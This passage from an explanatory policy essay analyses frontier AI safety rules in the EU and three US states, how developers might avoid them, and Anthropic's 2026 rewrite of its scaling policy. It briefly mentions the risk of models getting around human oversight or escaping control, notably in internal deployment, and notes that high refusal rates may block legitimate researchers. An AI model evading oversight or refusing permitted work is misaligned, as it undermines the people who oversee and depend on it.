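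OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed within days. The Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 also included Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in another way that it follows the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. No Chinese developer was on the list.

Meta refused to sign the Code, but the Act still applies to it. If the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, accepts a much weaker plan from Meta than the Code requires, the signatories will be at a disadvantage because they have taken on costs that a close rival avoids. Judging a plan that a company designed itself takes expertise, and the Code's drafters thought the AI Office had too little. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people.

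### What signatories have to do

A signatory must write a Safety and Security Framework, which is the Code's name for a safety framework. It has to finalise the document at least two weeks before it places the model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
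- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers

For each of these risks, the signatory defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one must be a tier that the signatory's current model has not reached. The signatory describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when its models will reach the next tier. It may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests.

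Before placing the model on the market, the signatory must also send the AI Office a report justifying this decision. Independent evaluators must test the model, unless the signatory has searched for qualified ones and failed to appoint any.

The public sees much less, since a signatory only has to publish summaries of its Framework and reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticises this because it leaves outsiders little to examine.

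### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The Code relaxes some of these requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing reference model. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous capabilities. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially raise the risk.

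If a model qualifies for every systemic risk, its developer doesn't have to get an independent evaluation before release, publish a summary of its report on the model, give outside researchers free access to the model after release, or update the report every six months. The developer still has to assess the model and report to the AI Office.

A developer that releases a smaller, cheaper version of its flagship model with the same safeguards can skip the outside evaluation if the smaller model scores lower on every test. The developer's next flagship will probably score higher than any of its earlier models, so the clause won't exempt it.

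A developer may use a reference model only if it has all the information it would need to assess that model itself, including the trained parameters. This mostly limits it to its own models, so it can't avoid the full rules just by citing a rival's risky model.

The definition of a reference model is more generous, because a model that was on the market before the Code's publication can qualify without having gone through the full assessment, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This matters less each year, because fewer new models are as weak as those of mid-2025.

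### Three state laws with nearly the same scope

The United States has no equivalent federal law, although members of Congress have proposed several. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes them as an apparently coordinated set. All three use the term "large frontier developer" for a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP and, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

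| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| Annual revenue | No minimum | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Duties begin | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for the framework |
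| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation |
| Outside check | Independent tests of the model, under the Code | No audit | No audit | Annual audit of the developer |

Illinois's law takes effect in January 2027, but at first large developers only have to meet lighter requirements, such as filing a disclosure statement with the state. The framework and annual audit requirements start a year later.

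These laws apply earlier in a model's life than the EU's. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model it intends to take past the threshold, whether or not it releases the model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also applies from the training stage. A frontier developer with lower revenues doesn't need a framework, but it must report serious safety incidents and publish basic information about each model it releases.

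The state fines are small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in annual revenue (an invented figure). The EU could fine it up to $600 million, but New York could fine it at most $1 million for a first violation, or 0.005% of its revenue. If the state catches one violation in four, the expected fine is at most $250,000. A developer could easily gain more than that by releasing a model a few weeks before a rival. The state fines look far too low to pass the test from the two-firm game, that the expected penalty must exceed the gain from carelessness. Bad publicity may deter a developer more, since a state attorney general would have to sue it in open court.

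### Who decides what the plan says

The state laws set the topics a framework must cover but leave its substance to the developer. New York and Illinois list the same ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while Illinois requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one.

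Neither law sets a limit on how dangerous a model may be. Suppose one developer promises to delay any model that gives a chemistry student significant help with a nerve agent. A second promises to delay a model only if it could guide someone with no training through every step. Both publish their frameworks and follow them, so both comply. The first then holds back a model for three months to improve its safeguards, while the second releases a similar one immediately. Both have been open about their precautions, as the law requires, but the second has taken weaker ones.

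The penalties could even favour the second developer. Both states can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a developer that promises more can be fined for more. The fines are probably too small to influence many decisions, but larger ones would give developers a stronger reason to promise less, unless the law also set a minimum standard.

Illinois's audit has the same limit. An independent auditor must check every year that a developer follows its framework, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York have no clear way to verify this. The Illinois auditor can report that a developer broke its promises, but isn't there to judge whether they were strict enough. Akerman compares the Illinois law to US securities rules, which make companies disclose facts and leave investors to judge them.

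Developers may also rewrite their frameworks. In New York and Illinois, a developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. The developer needs no one's approval, and the new version may be weaker.

The Code gives developers less freedom, but they still choose their own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable. CSET argues that defining the tiers in advance stops a developer from adjusting its tolerance when a release is due. This is true only if the developer doesn't change its Framework, which the Code allows it to do. The developer must explain each update and send it to the AI Office within five business days.

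A stronger protection is that the Framework must always be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond the best practice accepted among developers. If careful developers improve their methods, the others have to keep up. This requirement would bring the EU closer to a level playing field in precautions, if the AI Office can and will enforce it.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law, and the final text has no such ban. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found more broadly that the strictest state bills had failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law. New York's legislators noted that the major developers already published frameworks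 voluntarily. For those companies the law adds little cost, so it probably causes little leakage and gives careful developers little protection.

Disclosure could still be a first step toward regulation, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents California's approach as a way to build evidence for later rules. Publication also lets developers read their rivals' frameworks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint was easier to sustain when firms couldn't hide their progress, so publication may help sustain it a little even if the law sets no minimum standard.

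### Four developers

The table shows where four kinds of developer stand, assuming that each has a model above the relevant compute threshold.

| Developer | EU AI Act | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| French, selling in the EU | Covered | Framework required only if its revenue is above $500 million and it is active in the state |
| American, selling in the EU | Covered | Framework required if its revenue is above $500 million |
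| Chinese, publishing open weights, with no EU office | Probably covered, but hard to enforce | May be covered if its revenue is above $500 million, but hard to enforce |
| American, keeping its model for internal use | Mostly not covered | Framework required if its revenue is above $500 million |

Suppose a French developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and has €300 million in revenue (invented figures). It must comply with the AI Act, but it is too small for the US state laws. An American company of the same size that sells in the EU has the same duties, but must also appoint an authorised representative there. The French company would gain nothing by moving its headquarters to Boston, because it would still be selling in the EU. It is at a disadvantage against an American rival of its size that stays out of the EU and so has no framework duty anywhere. The two would compete only outside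 the EU, where the French company would still bear the cost of complying with the Act.

An American developer that sells in the EU, such as OpenAI or Google, has the most duties because both sets of rules apply to it. It can probably use much of the same framework to comply with both. CSET thinks developers are unlikely to train separate models for different jurisdictions because training is expensive. If so, precautions built into a model for the EU will also protect people elsewhere, which would be negative leakage. But a developer can apply other safeguards, such as filters on what users ask, in only some regions. It can also delay or skip a European release.

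An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The AI Act exempts free, open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. If a Chinese developer puts an open-weight model that poses systemic risk online for Europeans to download as part of its business, it has probably placed the model on the EU market. It would need an authorised representative in the EU and would have all four duties.

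The EU duties are harder to enforce if the company has no office, staff or assets in the EU, because the Commission may struggle to collect a fine. It could try to have the model removed from download sites, but it couldn't recall copies that people already have. European businesses could go on running those copies without the developer's help.

New York's law covers models that a company deploys in the state, and "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy, so publishing the weights online may be enough to bring a model under the law. Alibaba, whose revenue is far above the law's $500 million threshold, could need a framework for a model above 10^26 FLOP, while a Chinese start-up with an equally capable model would not. The state would find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the United States.

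An uncovered developer can also reduce the duties of covered ones by releasing a stronger open-weight model. Under the Code, a signatory doesn't have to apply the required protections against theft to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This exemption makes sense, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model.

New York and Illinois are stricter about dangerous information that is already public. Their definitions of catastrophic risk exclude it only if it is available from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model's answers by showing that a Chinese open-weight model gives the same ones.

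**An American developer that keeps its model for internal use** hasn't met the AI Act's main trigger, which is placing a model on the market. Under Recital 97, a model used purely for internal processes doesn't count as placed on the market, provided that those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It's unclear whether this exception covers a company that uses an unreleased model to help build the products it sells in Europe.

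If that company has signed the Code, the AI Office may still learn something about the unreleased model. The company's Framework must take account of the models it is developing or using, and its reports on released models must describe any plans to improve those models with the help of other AI models. But the Code requires a full risk assessment only before a model goes on the market, or when a later change makes a new assessment necessary.

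The state laws deal with internal use directly. In New York and Illinois, a large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. The developer doesn't have to publish a report on a model until it releases that model.

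A developer's location matters more when its model is unreleased. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models across the country. But a developer that offers its model to no one could avoid New York's law by doing all its work in Texas, since the law applies only to companies that develop, deploy or operate the model at least partly in New York.

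The revenue threshold leaves a larger gap. A start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors, train a model above 10^26 FLOP and sell nothing. Its revenue would then be too low for the state framework duties to apply, unless it belonged to a larger group. The AI Act's duties would generally not apply either if the start-up kept the model to itself.

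## Where frontier AI activity could move, and what has moved so far

A frontier developer can avoid the EU's duties without moving abroad. It can hold back a release, keep its best model for its own staff, or restructure its business so that the rules no longer apply. Even if it does none of these, its customers may switch to a developer that is harder for the EU to regulate. Some of these changes move business without moving the risk.

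### Comply, evade or leave

In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the choice as a game between a government and the companies it regulates. The government moves first by regulating what companies do on its territory. A company can then comply, leave the market or evade, which here means moving an activity to a country with looser rules while still hoping to serve customers in the first. The government can then tolerate evasion or extend its law to what companies do abroad.

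A digital service can evade regulation much more easily than a carmaker, whose cars customs officers can seize at the port. Google scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on copyright's fair-use defence, and then offered the service to Europeans too. EU copyright law didn't apply to the scanning because none of it took place in the EU.

Governments sometimes respond to such moves. After a US court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to give the FBI access to emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which requires American companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever their servers are. Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is relatively rare, partly because companies expect this kind of response.

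The game can end with no regulation, with compliance, with some companies complying while others evade, or with companies leaving. The AI Act skips the early rounds because it already applies to foreign developers that sell in the EU. A developer can't escape the Act by training a model in Texas and selling it in Paris, the equivalent of what Google did with books. It has to give up something, usually European sales of that model.

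So far there are more signs of patchy compliance than of activity moving elsewhere. The Act also requires developers to publish a summary of the data they trained each general-purpose model on. When enforcement began in August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries and estimated that another 20 models should have had one. Those 20 are cases of possible non-compliance, which, unlike evasion, doesn't require the developer to move anything. They are also weak evidence about compliance with safety frameworks, which cost more to carry out.

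### Holding back a release

The best data on delayed releases come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the research organisation GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI). It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the US, these companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

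GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the biggest regulatory barrier, especially where it restricts training on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have been affected more than text models. For example, OpenAI's video generator, Sora, had launched elsewhere but was still unavailable in the EU and the UK in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

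The study is weak evidence for or against an effect of the AI Act. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed anything, but the Act's duties applied only during the last ten months of the data, and enforcement began after the data ended. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, likewise expects any effect of the Act to appear in the coming years.

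The UK has broadly the same data protection law as the EU, yet companies held back fewer models there. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applies to language models. If that is right, the AI Office could prevent some delays by telling developers early what it will accept in a safety framework, without weakening its requirements.

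GovAI inferred the causes of the delays from public sources, and a company may prefer to blame regulation when its product wasn't ready. The percentages also give a minor model the same weight as a flagship. The delays look much less serious for the strongest models. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest on a standard index of capabilities. The EU waited once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, though developers could build on it from the same day as in the US.

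Delays have also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, every model these companies released publicly reached the EU and UK on time. Several others went only to selected organisations. US export controls also led Anthropic to withdraw its widely available Fable model. GovAI suggests that US national security policy may now be a bigger barrier to European access than European regulation.

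Market size is the main deterrent to withholding a model. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers earn their margins in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay costs them money. He was writing about American limits on access, but a delay in Europe has a similar cost. Suppose a model earns its profit evenly over 26 weeks and a fifth of it comes from the EU (invented figures). A ten-week European delay, about as long as that of Claude 3 Opus, would then cost nearly 8% of that profit.

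This may be why companies have mostly not acted on threats to leave. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if the regulations were too strict, according to a Reuters report cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). Two years later OpenAI signed the Code of Practice. Future absences from the European market may be harder to explain, because the Commission can now itself restrict access to a model (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

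Whether Europeans are safer without a model depends on the kind of harm. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or manipulates its users, people who can't use it avoid that harm without making anyone elsewhere worse off.

A pandemic is different because if the same model helps someone in another country make a pathogen, Europeans can catch the disease even if they could never use the model. Withholding the model from the EU stops only attackers who would have used it there, and some of them could connect through a server abroad. If 15% of potential attackers live in the EU (another invented figure), the chance of such an attack falls by 15% at most. Withholding the model also doesn't reduce the chance that the developer loses control of it on its own computers.

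A late European release can also weaken the Code's safety assessment, which is due only before the model enters the EU market. If the developer has been selling the model in America for three months by then, any global danger it poses will have existed for those three months too.

### Moving training or headquarters

A developer that moves its data centres, researchers or head office out of the EU must still comply with the AI Act if it keeps selling there. The EU also has little frontier training to lose. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that advanced model development and large-scale computing remain concentrated in a few countries. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, describes Europe as a consumer of open models that come overwhelmingly from American and Chinese laboratories. Europe is more likely to miss out on new data centres than to lose existing training, a loss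 much like the investment leakage in the carbon studies.

A company choosing a site for a data centre needs chips, a large and reliable supply of electricity, and engineers it can hire. A place that lacks any of these can't make up for it with lenient safety rules. Where several places have all three, regulation could decide between them. Lancieri and colleagues suggested that President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several earlier safety and transparency measures, might invite companies to move operations to the US. This was conjecture, and three American states have since adopted framework duties of their own.

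Countries may also compete for companies by taxing and regulating them lightly. Lancieri and colleagues describe how Ireland attracted technology companies this way, while other EU countries bore some of the costs. Frontier developers would gain less from moving to such a country within the EU, because the AI Office supervises their models wherever in the EU the developers are based.

Where a model is trained has little effect on how dangerous it is, since people can use it from anywhere. Moving the work mainly changes which government can inspect the premises, question the staff or seize the computers. The risk could rise if the new location is easier for thieves to break into or if its government wouldn't step in during an emergency, and it could fall if the new location is better protected.

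### Keeping the model inside the company

A developer can keep a model off the market and still profit from it by letting its own engineers use it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question whether the Act covers such use.

A model may be more dangerous inside the company than it would be in public. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that developers often give their staff "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to read the company's private code, run programs on its servers and start new training runs, none of which a public chatbot can do. But far fewer people can misuse a model that only employees can reach, so keeping it internal lowers the risk from malicious customers, while the risks of theft, rogue employees and loss of control remain.

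Outsiders also learn less about a model that a company uses only internally. When a company releases a model, customers complain, researchers test it and journalists write about it. Regulators don't get this information about an internal model, so they have to rely on what the company tells them. Under the state laws, that is normally a summary every three months. If engineers retrain the model once a week, they will produce about 13 versions between summaries.

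Internal use affects later products too, because developers use today's models to build the next ones. Kwon and Casper cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code. They also cite OpenAI's aim to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026. That month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached this goal.

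Holding back a strong model permanently would be very expensive, since a developer has to pay for its computers. Ball's argument about the short window for profits also applies here. But using a model internally for a few months before releasing it costs much less and may give the developer a lead in research.

Most of this internal use isn't leakage, because developers would do it without any law. Suppose a developer would normally use a model internally for two months before releasing it, but waits five months to put off the EU assessment. Only the extra three months result from the duty. GovAI's data can't show such a delay, because they compare release dates in Europe with those in the US, and this developer would release late in both.

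### Customers who switch

If covered developers become slower, more expensive or more cautious, customers can switch to other developers' models. Many of the alternatives are open-weight models from China. EU rules may formally cover their developers, but the EU would struggle to punish them.

These models are still behind the best closed ones. In late September 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the top score on its Intelligence Index, 58. SiliconANGLE reported that month that Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, in a comparison that put another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, at 44. On these figures, the best open-weight model was about 12 points behind, or a fifth of the leader's score. The gap in points doesn't show how many months behind it was. The index also measures general ability, so a model could be closer to the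 frontier in biology or hacking than its overall score suggests.

A model behind the frontier can also be dangerous. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the success rate of AI agents rose from 5% to 96% in about two years, according to CEPS. At that rate, a model a year behind today's best may be much more capable than the models that alarmed people two years ago.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models how an open release affects a developer that is holding back. The effect differs between users, because a user needs both an adequate substitute and the means to run it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 along with six smaller versions that need much less hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, far more than an ordinary computer has. Moonshot offered it as an online service on 16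 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, so customers without such hardware could use the model before the weights were available.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a covered developer holds back a dangerous capability for twelve months, but an open-weight model with the same capability appears after five. The restraint delays attackers who can run the open model by five months and other attackers by twelve. The developer bears the losses from holding back for all twelve months.

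But this is leakage only if the covered developer's restraint sends customers, revenue or talent to the open-weight rival, and the rival becomes more dangerous as a result. If the rival would have released its model on the same day anyway, the duty has achieved less than its supporters hoped but has not added to anyone's risk. A customer who pays for Moonshot's online service contributes much more to its next model than someone who downloads the free weights.

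Fast imitation supports two opposite conclusions. CEPS argues that restraint by closed developers works only until open models catch up, because anyone can then run the weights without safeguards. Abiri argues that fast imitation makes deregulation pointless, since a country that gives up safety rules for speed gains a lead that soon disappears. He cites a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Both can be right, because if capabilities spread within months, a country gains little time through either caution or haste. The case for a duty then depends more on whether it makes the models themselves safer.

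Switching doesn't always mean weaker safeguards. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested how often models refuse prompts about biological research. Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of them, the highest rate in the test, while DeepSeek V3.2 refused 0.6%. Six American models refused 4.3% or fewer. Refusal rates depended more on which company supplied the model than on which region it came from, though the test included only one European model and was too small to detect a moderate difference between regions.

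A model with a high refusal rate may also be refusing legitimate researchers, so the rate isn't a direct measure of safety. The study also tested models as companies serve them, including any filters the companies add, but someone who downloads open weights can leave those filters out. A European laboratory that switches from one online service to another may therefore end up with stricter safeguards, but an attacker who wants no safeguards will download a model instead.

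### Restructuring around the rules

Some companies may stay where they are and keep selling, but arrange their business so that lighter rules apply. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call this "avoision", conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. They expect companies to try it by staying outside the AI Act's scope, using its exemptions, or moving into a category with fewer duties.

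One exemption covers AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Yew and colleagues compare it to the research exemption in international whaling rules, under which Japan killed about 330 whales a year. A developer could similarly describe an internal model as a research project while using it for much of the company's ordinary work.

Developers could also train models just below the EU's computing threshold. A developer planning to use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold, could stop at 0.99 × 10^25 instead. It would use a tenth less computing power and avoid the presumption of systemic risk, unless the Commission designated the model anyway. A developer whose next model needs ten times the threshold can't do this and stay competitive, so this option suits companies near the threshold, as in the due diligence directive.

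Yew and colleagues cite some estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for an AI system, or 17% of development costs. A small company might restructure to save that much. The sum is trivial for a frontier developer, which would have a stronger reason to restructure if it could avoid a delay or a restriction on what it can sell. It would have to weigh that benefit against lawyers' fees, awkward product design and the chance that a regulator or court rejects the arrangement.

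Yew and colleagues wrote in 2025 that little avoision around the Act had been documented, which is unsurprising since most of the Act didn't yet apply. A company that used avoision would sell much the same model to the same people, without the precautions the law was meant to bring about, so the risk would remain. On paper, though, all of the company's risk would move from the covered group to the uncovered one, as with a polluting plant that changes owner and keeps running.

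### Applying EU rules everywhere

Companies can also do the opposite and apply EU rules to everything they sell, which is called the Brussels effect. In a summary of their work, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give the example of Apple, which adopted USB-C worldwide when the EU required a common charging port. The effect occurs when the market is too big to abandon and making two versions of a product costs more than applying the strictest rule to everything.

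For a safety framework, the Brussels effect would be negative leakage, and it is most likely for precautions built into the model or its security. Removing dangerous biological data before training changes the model for all users, as does retraining it to fix a flaw found during the EU assessment. Securing the servers that hold a model's weights also protects people everywhere. Regional filters don't protect people elsewhere, and reporting to the AI Office may not change what a developer does in any region.

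The legal scholar Chinmayi Arun is less hopeful. She argues that the major AI companies depend on global markets and experiment on vulnerable people in countries with permissive rules, according to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center (2025). If so, a strict European rule may push the riskiest trials towards people with the least protection. The two effects could occur in the same company, which could use one set of weights worldwide but try out a new feature first where no regulator will object.

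Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the EU will set the world's AI rules. Governments see too much at stake in AI to let a foreign power regulate it, and Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching some AI products in Europe. They expect countries to set their own policies on matters such as training data and computing infrastructure, and to cooperate occasionally where it benefits them. Their forecast covers AI rules in general, but a safety framework may be easier to share because the catastrophes it addresses would hurt every country.

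The evidence so far doesn't settle whether EU rules shape what developers do elsewhere. About 89% of the releases that GovAI studied reached the EU without a delay, which suggests that developers mostly build one product for the US and the EU, but doesn't show whose rules shaped it. American state laws, the EU's rules and the companies' own frameworks have also become more alike. CSIS attributes this to governments and companies influencing each other, and finds that they still disagree on important definitions. A developer that takes the same precautions in the US and the EU may therefore be following EU rules, or the EU may have based its rules on what the developer already did.

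### A leakage rate for catastrophes

The carbon formula can be adapted to risk by defining the leakage rate as the rise in risk from uncovered developers divided by the fall in risk from covered ones.

Suppose two frontier developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year (all figures here are invented). A plan duty applies to one and lowers its risk to 1%. Some of its customers go to the rival, which uses the money to build stronger models in a hurry, and the rival's risk rises to 2.4%. The rival's increase of 0.4 percentage points offsets 40% of the 1-point reduction, so the leakage rate is 40%.

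The combined risk is the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe. Before the duty, the chance that neither does is 0.98 × 0.98, or 96.04%, so the combined risk is 3.96%. After the duty, the combined risk falls to 1 − 0.99 × 0.976, or 3.38%, even though the rival's own risk rises from 2% to 2.4%.

| Rival's risk after the duty | Leakage rate | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | −20% | 2.78% |
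| 2.0% | 0% | 2.98% |
| 2.4% | 40% | 3.38% |
| 2.99% | 99% | 3.96% |
| 3.4% | 140% | 4.37% |

The duty leaves the combined risk unchanged when the rival's risk reaches about 3%. The exact figure is slightly lower, at 2.99%, because a year in which both developers cause a catastrophe counts only once towards the combined risk, and such years are a little rarer when one developer is much safer than the other.

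All this assumes that the two risks are independent, so that a catastrophe at one developer does not change the chance of one at the other. They may not be, for instance if both developers rely on the same faulty safety test. Making one developer safer helps little if the other is likely to fail in the same circumstances. In the extreme case, the safer developer would cause a catastrophe only in years when the other did too. The combined risk would then equal the larger of the two risks, and the duty would raise it from 2% to 2.4%, even with a leakage rate of only 40%.

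With more rivals, smaller increases in each one's risk can cancel out the benefit of the duty. Suppose the covered developer has five uncovered rivals, all six start at 2%, and the duty again lowers the covered developer's risk to 1%. If each rival's risk rises by a quarter of a percentage point, the increases total 1.25 points and the leakage rate is 125%. If the risks are independent, the combined risk rises from 11.4% to 11.6%.

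## Do AI developers weaken their plans because of rivals?

A careless developer can raise risk even if it takes no customers from a careful one, because the careful one may loosen its own plan for fear of falling behind. Companies seldom admit to loosening their plans for this reason, but Anthropic has explained in detail why it rewrote its safety framework in 2026, and much of the explanation is about other companies.

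### From a commitment to a recommendation

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first framework of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund's analysis on GovAI's research blog, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

The early versions used if-then rules. If a model became capable enough to help someone build a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place. If it didn't, it would pause development and deployment until it did.

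The first version of Anthropic's policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, allowed this in much less extreme circumstances. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections, and it would then press the US government to act.

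On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to the protections it already had against chemical and biological misuse. Tougher measures, including security strong enough to stop most state-backed attackers from stealing a model, are now recommendations to the industry.

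Williams and Freund point out that this reverses Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and will adopt stricter ones if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, because the weaker safeguards then stay in place where the strict ones used to. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to judge.

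### A leakage argument

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and keeps the reasoning from February. Anthropic argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections. Under this argument, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

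Anthropic is making a strong claim: in the terms used for carbon, the leakage rate of a lone pause could exceed 100%. Suppose four developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and one pauses, which cuts its own risk to 0.5% (invented figures). To cancel that 1.5-point reduction, the risk from each of the other three would have to rise to about 2.5%. It's hard to see why a month's pause by one competitor would make the others a quarter more dangerous. Such an increase would be easier to believe if the pause lasted two years and the company's customers, investors and engineers went to its rivals.

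A careful developer can also make its rivals safer without any business moving between them if they use its safety research, much as factories abroad benefit from cleaner technology developed under a carbon price. A developer that falls far behind may have less to teach them. But if rivals would behave the same way whether or not it paused, pausing alone doesn't make any of them more dangerous.

Anthropic writes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It changed its policy because of a forecast, so the change is good evidence of what Anthropic expects competition to do, but weaker evidence of what competition has done.

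In announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) blamed not only rivals but also a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of telling when a model has crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Some of the measures it had once envisaged may also be more than any single company can achieve. The research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". A law that bound every developer equally would not make it possible, though it might give all of them more time to work on it.

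### Three scenarios

In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic makes three commitments that depend on its competitors. Two apply only to "highly capable" models. Roughly, a model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI research has sped up dramatically because AI is doing it.

| Scenario | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
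| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall safety, and delay as needed until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay anything |

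The size of a company's lead limits how long the commitment requires it to delay. If Anthropic were four months ahead, its duty to delay would end in less than four months unless its rivals also slowed down, because the delay would use up the lead.

Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors applies only if it has strong evidence that every competitor close to building such a model has good safeguards. Suppose there are four such competitors, and Anthropic has an 80% chance of having that evidence for each one. If these chances are independent, the commitment applies only 41% of the time.

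The table leaves out a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is where the models of racing predict that firms will cut precautions. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause even in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but it doesn't promise one. It does promise to publish a report if it decides that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk and goes ahead partly because rivals would impose much of that risk anyway. The report must explain how its safeguards compare with theirs, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

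Other developers' frameworks also take competitors into account. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might lower its safeguards if another developer released a system with similarly dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. It would first confirm that this had happened and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It would also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind was vaguer in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. It recommended its safeguards to the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

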